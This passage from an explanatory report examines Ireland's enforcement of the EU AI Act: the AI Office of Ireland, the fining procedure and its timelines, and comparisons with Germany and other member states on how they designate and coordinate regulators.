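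- Alan Smeaton, an emeritus professor of computing at Dublin City University

The statute limits the chair and three of the first members to four-year terms and the other three to three-year terms, so the article's figure of five years is probably wrong.

Less is publicly known about the Office's resources. It had a "skeleton staff" while the government was still preparing the legislation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment did not give a budget or staff number when it announced Byrne's appointment.

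The Office's first annual report may not appear until the end of June 2028, because the Office existed for only five months of 2026 and the statute lets it cover that period together with 2027. Its audited accounts should appear earlier. Freedom of information requests can reach only records about the Office's general administration, which should include staffing and spending.

According to Institute of Directors Ireland, national authorities have been able to enforce the bans and most of the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. The first enforcement under the new statute is likely to be a notice rather than a fine. Under the adjudication procedure, a company normally has a total of 58 working days, almost twelve weeks, to make submissions and to appeal. The investigation, the adjudicator's deliberations and the court hearing take additional time. The minister must also set the criteria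 for adjudicators and their pay before any of this can start, so a fine by this route was never likely before the end of 2026.

The government promised further legislation for autumn 2026, partly to reflect the Digital Omnibus. The Irish statute already needs updating because its rule on how fundamental rights bodies request documents follows the original Article 77, which the Omnibus replaced six days after the President signed the statute.

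## How does Ireland's arrangement compare with those of other member states?

Most member states, like Ireland, are sharing enforcement of the AI Act among regulators they already had. To coordinate them, Ireland created a separate central office that cannot seek fines, whereas other countries usually give that role to a regulator that handles AI cases itself. Ireland also designated its first authorities before the August 2025 deadline, which most states missed.

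### Five other countries

The table compares Ireland with five countries that chose different arrangements. The details for Finland, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain come from an overview that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, last updated on 17 June 2026. The details for Germany come from *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the country's official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt.

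| Country | Authorities | Lead body | Is the lead body new? | Its power over the others | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | 15, of which 13 do market surveillance | AI Office of Ireland | Yes | Coordinates only | Yes; the Office since 31 July 2026 |
| Finland | Several for market surveillance, four notifying | Transport and Communications Agency (Traficom), as single point of contact | No | None reported | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
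| Netherlands | Ten, each with both roles | Data Protection Authority and State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure | No | Coordinate | No; draft law as of June 2026 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency, the financial supervisor, and many product and state authorities | Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) | No, but it has a new chamber and a new coordination centre | Coordinates only | Yes, since 29 July 2026 |
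| Italy | Two named agencies, one for each role | National Cybersecurity Agency | No | None reported | Yes, since 10 October 2025 |
| Spain | AI supervisory agency (AESIA) and sectoral authorities | AESIA | Yes, created in 2023 | None reported | Partly; draft law as of June 2026 |

The overview's entries are short, so "none reported" doesn't rule out some binding power in Finland, Italy or Spain. The Dutch and Spanish drafts may also have changed since June.

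Member states' arrangements fall on a range between a single regulator and a distributed system. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, but sectoral authorities still take part in supervision. Germany made its network regulator the lead authority and left finance and regulated products with their existing supervisors. Cyprus comes closest to a single regulator because its Commissioner of Communications holds every role. Even there, the default under Article 74 is that product and financial regulators keep their own fields.

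Counts of authorities vary widely depending on whether they include existing product regulators. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, counted these regulators only if the national law or draft named them, and found that states planned between 1 and 13 market surveillance authorities each. The law firm CMS included the product regulators in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Its figure probably overstates how many bodies will handle AI cases, since it covers regulators for 38 categories of product.

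### What Germany does differently

Germany is the most useful comparison because its law is recent and detailed. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, is responsible for every AI system that the law doesn't assign to another authority. According to Schäfer, in *Bundesnetzagentur*, the agency's responsibilities include AI in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as the AI Act's bans and transparency duties.

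Unlike Germany, Ireland has no default authority, so its supervision has gaps, such as exam-marking software. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency would supervise a company that sells this software, although the authorities of the federal states would oversee state schools that used it. It is also unclear who in Ireland would supervise a software company that sells a loan-scoring system to a bank. German law could be read as giving this job to the financial supervisor, BaFin, but if BaFin isn't responsible, the Federal Network Agency is.

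A default authority doesn't give each company a single supervisor, though. BVR, which represents Germany's cooperative banks, objected that the government's draft divided responsibility for banks between BaFin and the Federal Network Agency, but the final law kept the division. BaFin supervises AI directly connected with regulated financial activity, so a German bank would answer to BaFin for its loan system and to the Federal Network Agency for its hiring system. An Irish bank would probably also answer to different regulators for the two systems.

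German businesses also doubted that the structure was simple. Their chambers of commerce called parts of the draft opaque and hard to follow, and stressed that companies need to see quickly which authority is responsible for them (DIHK, 2026).

Coordination in Germany works much as it does in Ireland. A new centre inside the Federal Network Agency provides expertise to other authorities on request and works towards consistent answers to legal questions that cut across sectors. The agency also takes complaints and forwards them to the right authority. But nobody can settle a disagreement between two authorities over how to interpret the AI Act. *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, contrasts this with data protection law, under which the European Data Protection Board can resolve disagreements between national authorities.

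The main difference is that the German coordination centre belongs to an agency with a large AI caseload of its own, so its specialists should get regular practice. The AI Office of Ireland is a separate body that mostly has to learn from cases run by others, so ComReg's warning about experts with too few cases could also apply to it. But regulators may find it easier to take advice from a separate office because it isn't competing with them for cases.

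### Police and other public bodies

Countries also differ in who supervises high-risk AI used by the police, border guards and courts. Ireland gave this work to its Data Protection Commission. Germany created a chamber inside the Federal Network Agency, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents. The chamber must act independently and report to parliament every year. But state authorities supervise the AI that state bodies use, including state police forces.

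Simmons & Simmons note that Article 74 may allow only a body that already existed to take the place of the data protection authority, which would put the chamber's legal basis in doubt. Other language versions of the AI Act are more open, so the courts may have to decide.

Of the 14 national plans in Pinto's study, nine made the data protection authority a market surveillance authority and five, including those of Germany and Italy, gave it no role. Germany's data protection authorities objected to being left out, and Pinto quotes them as calling the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". The European Data Protection Board had recommended using data protection authorities for high-risk AI because of their independence and experience.

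Ireland made the more common choice here, and it probably offers better protection against political pressure. German law is weak in this respect because the Federal Network Agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to act when it suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the rules. The agency can set a deadline, but if the two don't agree by then, the ministry takes over the case. Ireland has a similar problem because the Health Service Executive has a say over cases against itself.

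Germany does not fine public bodies under the AI Act, while Ireland caps their fines. But at the start of August 2026, Ireland's new fining procedure did not yet cover the Data Protection Commission, so it seems neither country could fine a police force under the Act.

### Is Ireland an exception?

Ireland's division of enforcement among fifteen authorities differs from Spain's use of a dedicated agency, but it is a common approach in Europe. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a study from Ireland's ADAPT research centre, classifies the arrangements of the 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It lists twenty of the 30 countries (67%) as "federated", meaning that existing sectoral authorities share enforcement, eight (26.7%) as centralised and two as undefined.

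These categories are rough. The study counts Germany and the Netherlands as centralised, even though German law keeps many sectoral authorities and the Dutch draft law names ten. It also counts Austria, Belgium and Estonia as centralised, but the Future of Life Institute found in June that none of them had appointed a market surveillance authority. By elimination, it must count Cyprus as federated. Correcting the entries for Germany, the Netherlands and Cyprus would still leave 21 of 30 in the federated group, so the main finding seems to hold.

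Ireland has more authorities than most member states, but it isn't alone. Pinto reports that France planned 17 market surveillance authorities, and an official Latvian report suggested 12 to 14. Each country would use an existing consumer protection body as its single point of contact.

### The deadline and the "first six"

In September 2025 the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment claimed that Ireland was among the first six member states to designate their authorities. It did not name the other five. The claim looks right for the first ten authorities Ireland designated, but it is misleading for the full list of fifteen.

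Denmark, Lithuania and Ireland had designated authorities in law by the deadline of 2 August 2025. Pinto counted only the first two because her data ended on 23 July, two days before the Irish minister signed the first designations. Cyprus had also announced its authority and notified the Commission. In September, Euronews (2025) reported that seven countries had a single point of contact on the Commission's public list: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. A later version of the list marked the last three as awaiting a final national decision. It's therefore hard to find more than five countries that could have been ahead of Ireland.

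Ireland had met the Act's minimum on time but had not covered the whole Act, because the other five authorities on its list still had no legal designation.

About 24 of the 27 member states had not designated authorities in law by the deadline. The number is slightly lower if it excludes countries such as Cyprus that had notified the Commission without publishing a law. A week before the deadline, 21 states had not submitted a bill to their parliaments, and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use.

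Pinto attributes the delays to slow legislatures, national politics and disputes over which body should get which powers. France had trouble dividing powers between authorities, and early elections delayed Germany. Ireland did not have to wait for parliament because the minister could make the first designations by regulation. This probably explains much of its speed, but it also meant that Irish regulators waited another year for the statute giving them new powers to investigate and fine.

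Progress since then has been slow. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had designated both kinds of authority by June 2026, twelve had partly done so and six had designated neither. Germany's law raises the first figure to ten, and other states may have followed. Poland's lower house, for example, passed a bill on 11 June to create a new AI commission.

The count of ten is approximate. It includes Denmark, whose law took effect on 2 August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had still not designated a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. This may be because the Danish law covered only the rules that already applied, such as the bans, and not the transparency duties that began in August 2026. The overview also treats all fifteen Irish authorities as designated by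 the 2025 regulations, which covered only ten.

The Commission's list gives a lower figure. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the list had eight single points of contact in March 2026, only one more than in September. But Finland was missing even though its law was already in force, so the list seems to lag behind national decisions. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate an authority.

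### Which model works better?

Nobody seems to have measured yet how member states' arrangements compare in practice. Pinto used public documents collected between February and July 2025 to compare how many authorities states chose and whether they were new. Cabas Arráiz catalogued 72 bodies and their legal roles, with primary sources for 60 of them. Neither study compared the authorities' staffing, how quickly they handle cases or how consistent their decisions are. Marcelin reports researchers' concern that national enforcement could be uneven, but gives no data.

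The Irish parliament didn't have a detailed comparison either. Lynch and Davis intended to include one in their briefing on the bill but ran out of time.

Pinto plausibly argues that existing regulators can draw on experience, while new ones may lose time organising themselves, although they can build their structure around AI from the start. The June 2026 overview gives this some support, since none of the nine states that had finished designating their authorities had created a new agency to enforce the Act. Spain and Poland had both chosen a new agency and had not finished, even though Spain's dates from 2023. However, these are only two countries, and several states that chose existing regulators were also late, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden.

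Better evidence will take time. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so regulators have had few cases to compare.

### Technology companies based in Ireland

Many large technology companies, including Google and Meta, have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads their cross-border cases under the GDPR's "one-stop shop". The AI Act has no equivalent rule. Each country's authorities oversee the AI systems on their own market, so a French regulator can investigate a company's product without waiting for an Irish one. The European Commission's AI Office also supervises much of what these companies build, including their general-purpose models. Irish regulators still oversee some of what these companies do, such as using another firm's software to hire staff in Dublin. But Ireland probably still influences their AI mainly through data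 protection law.
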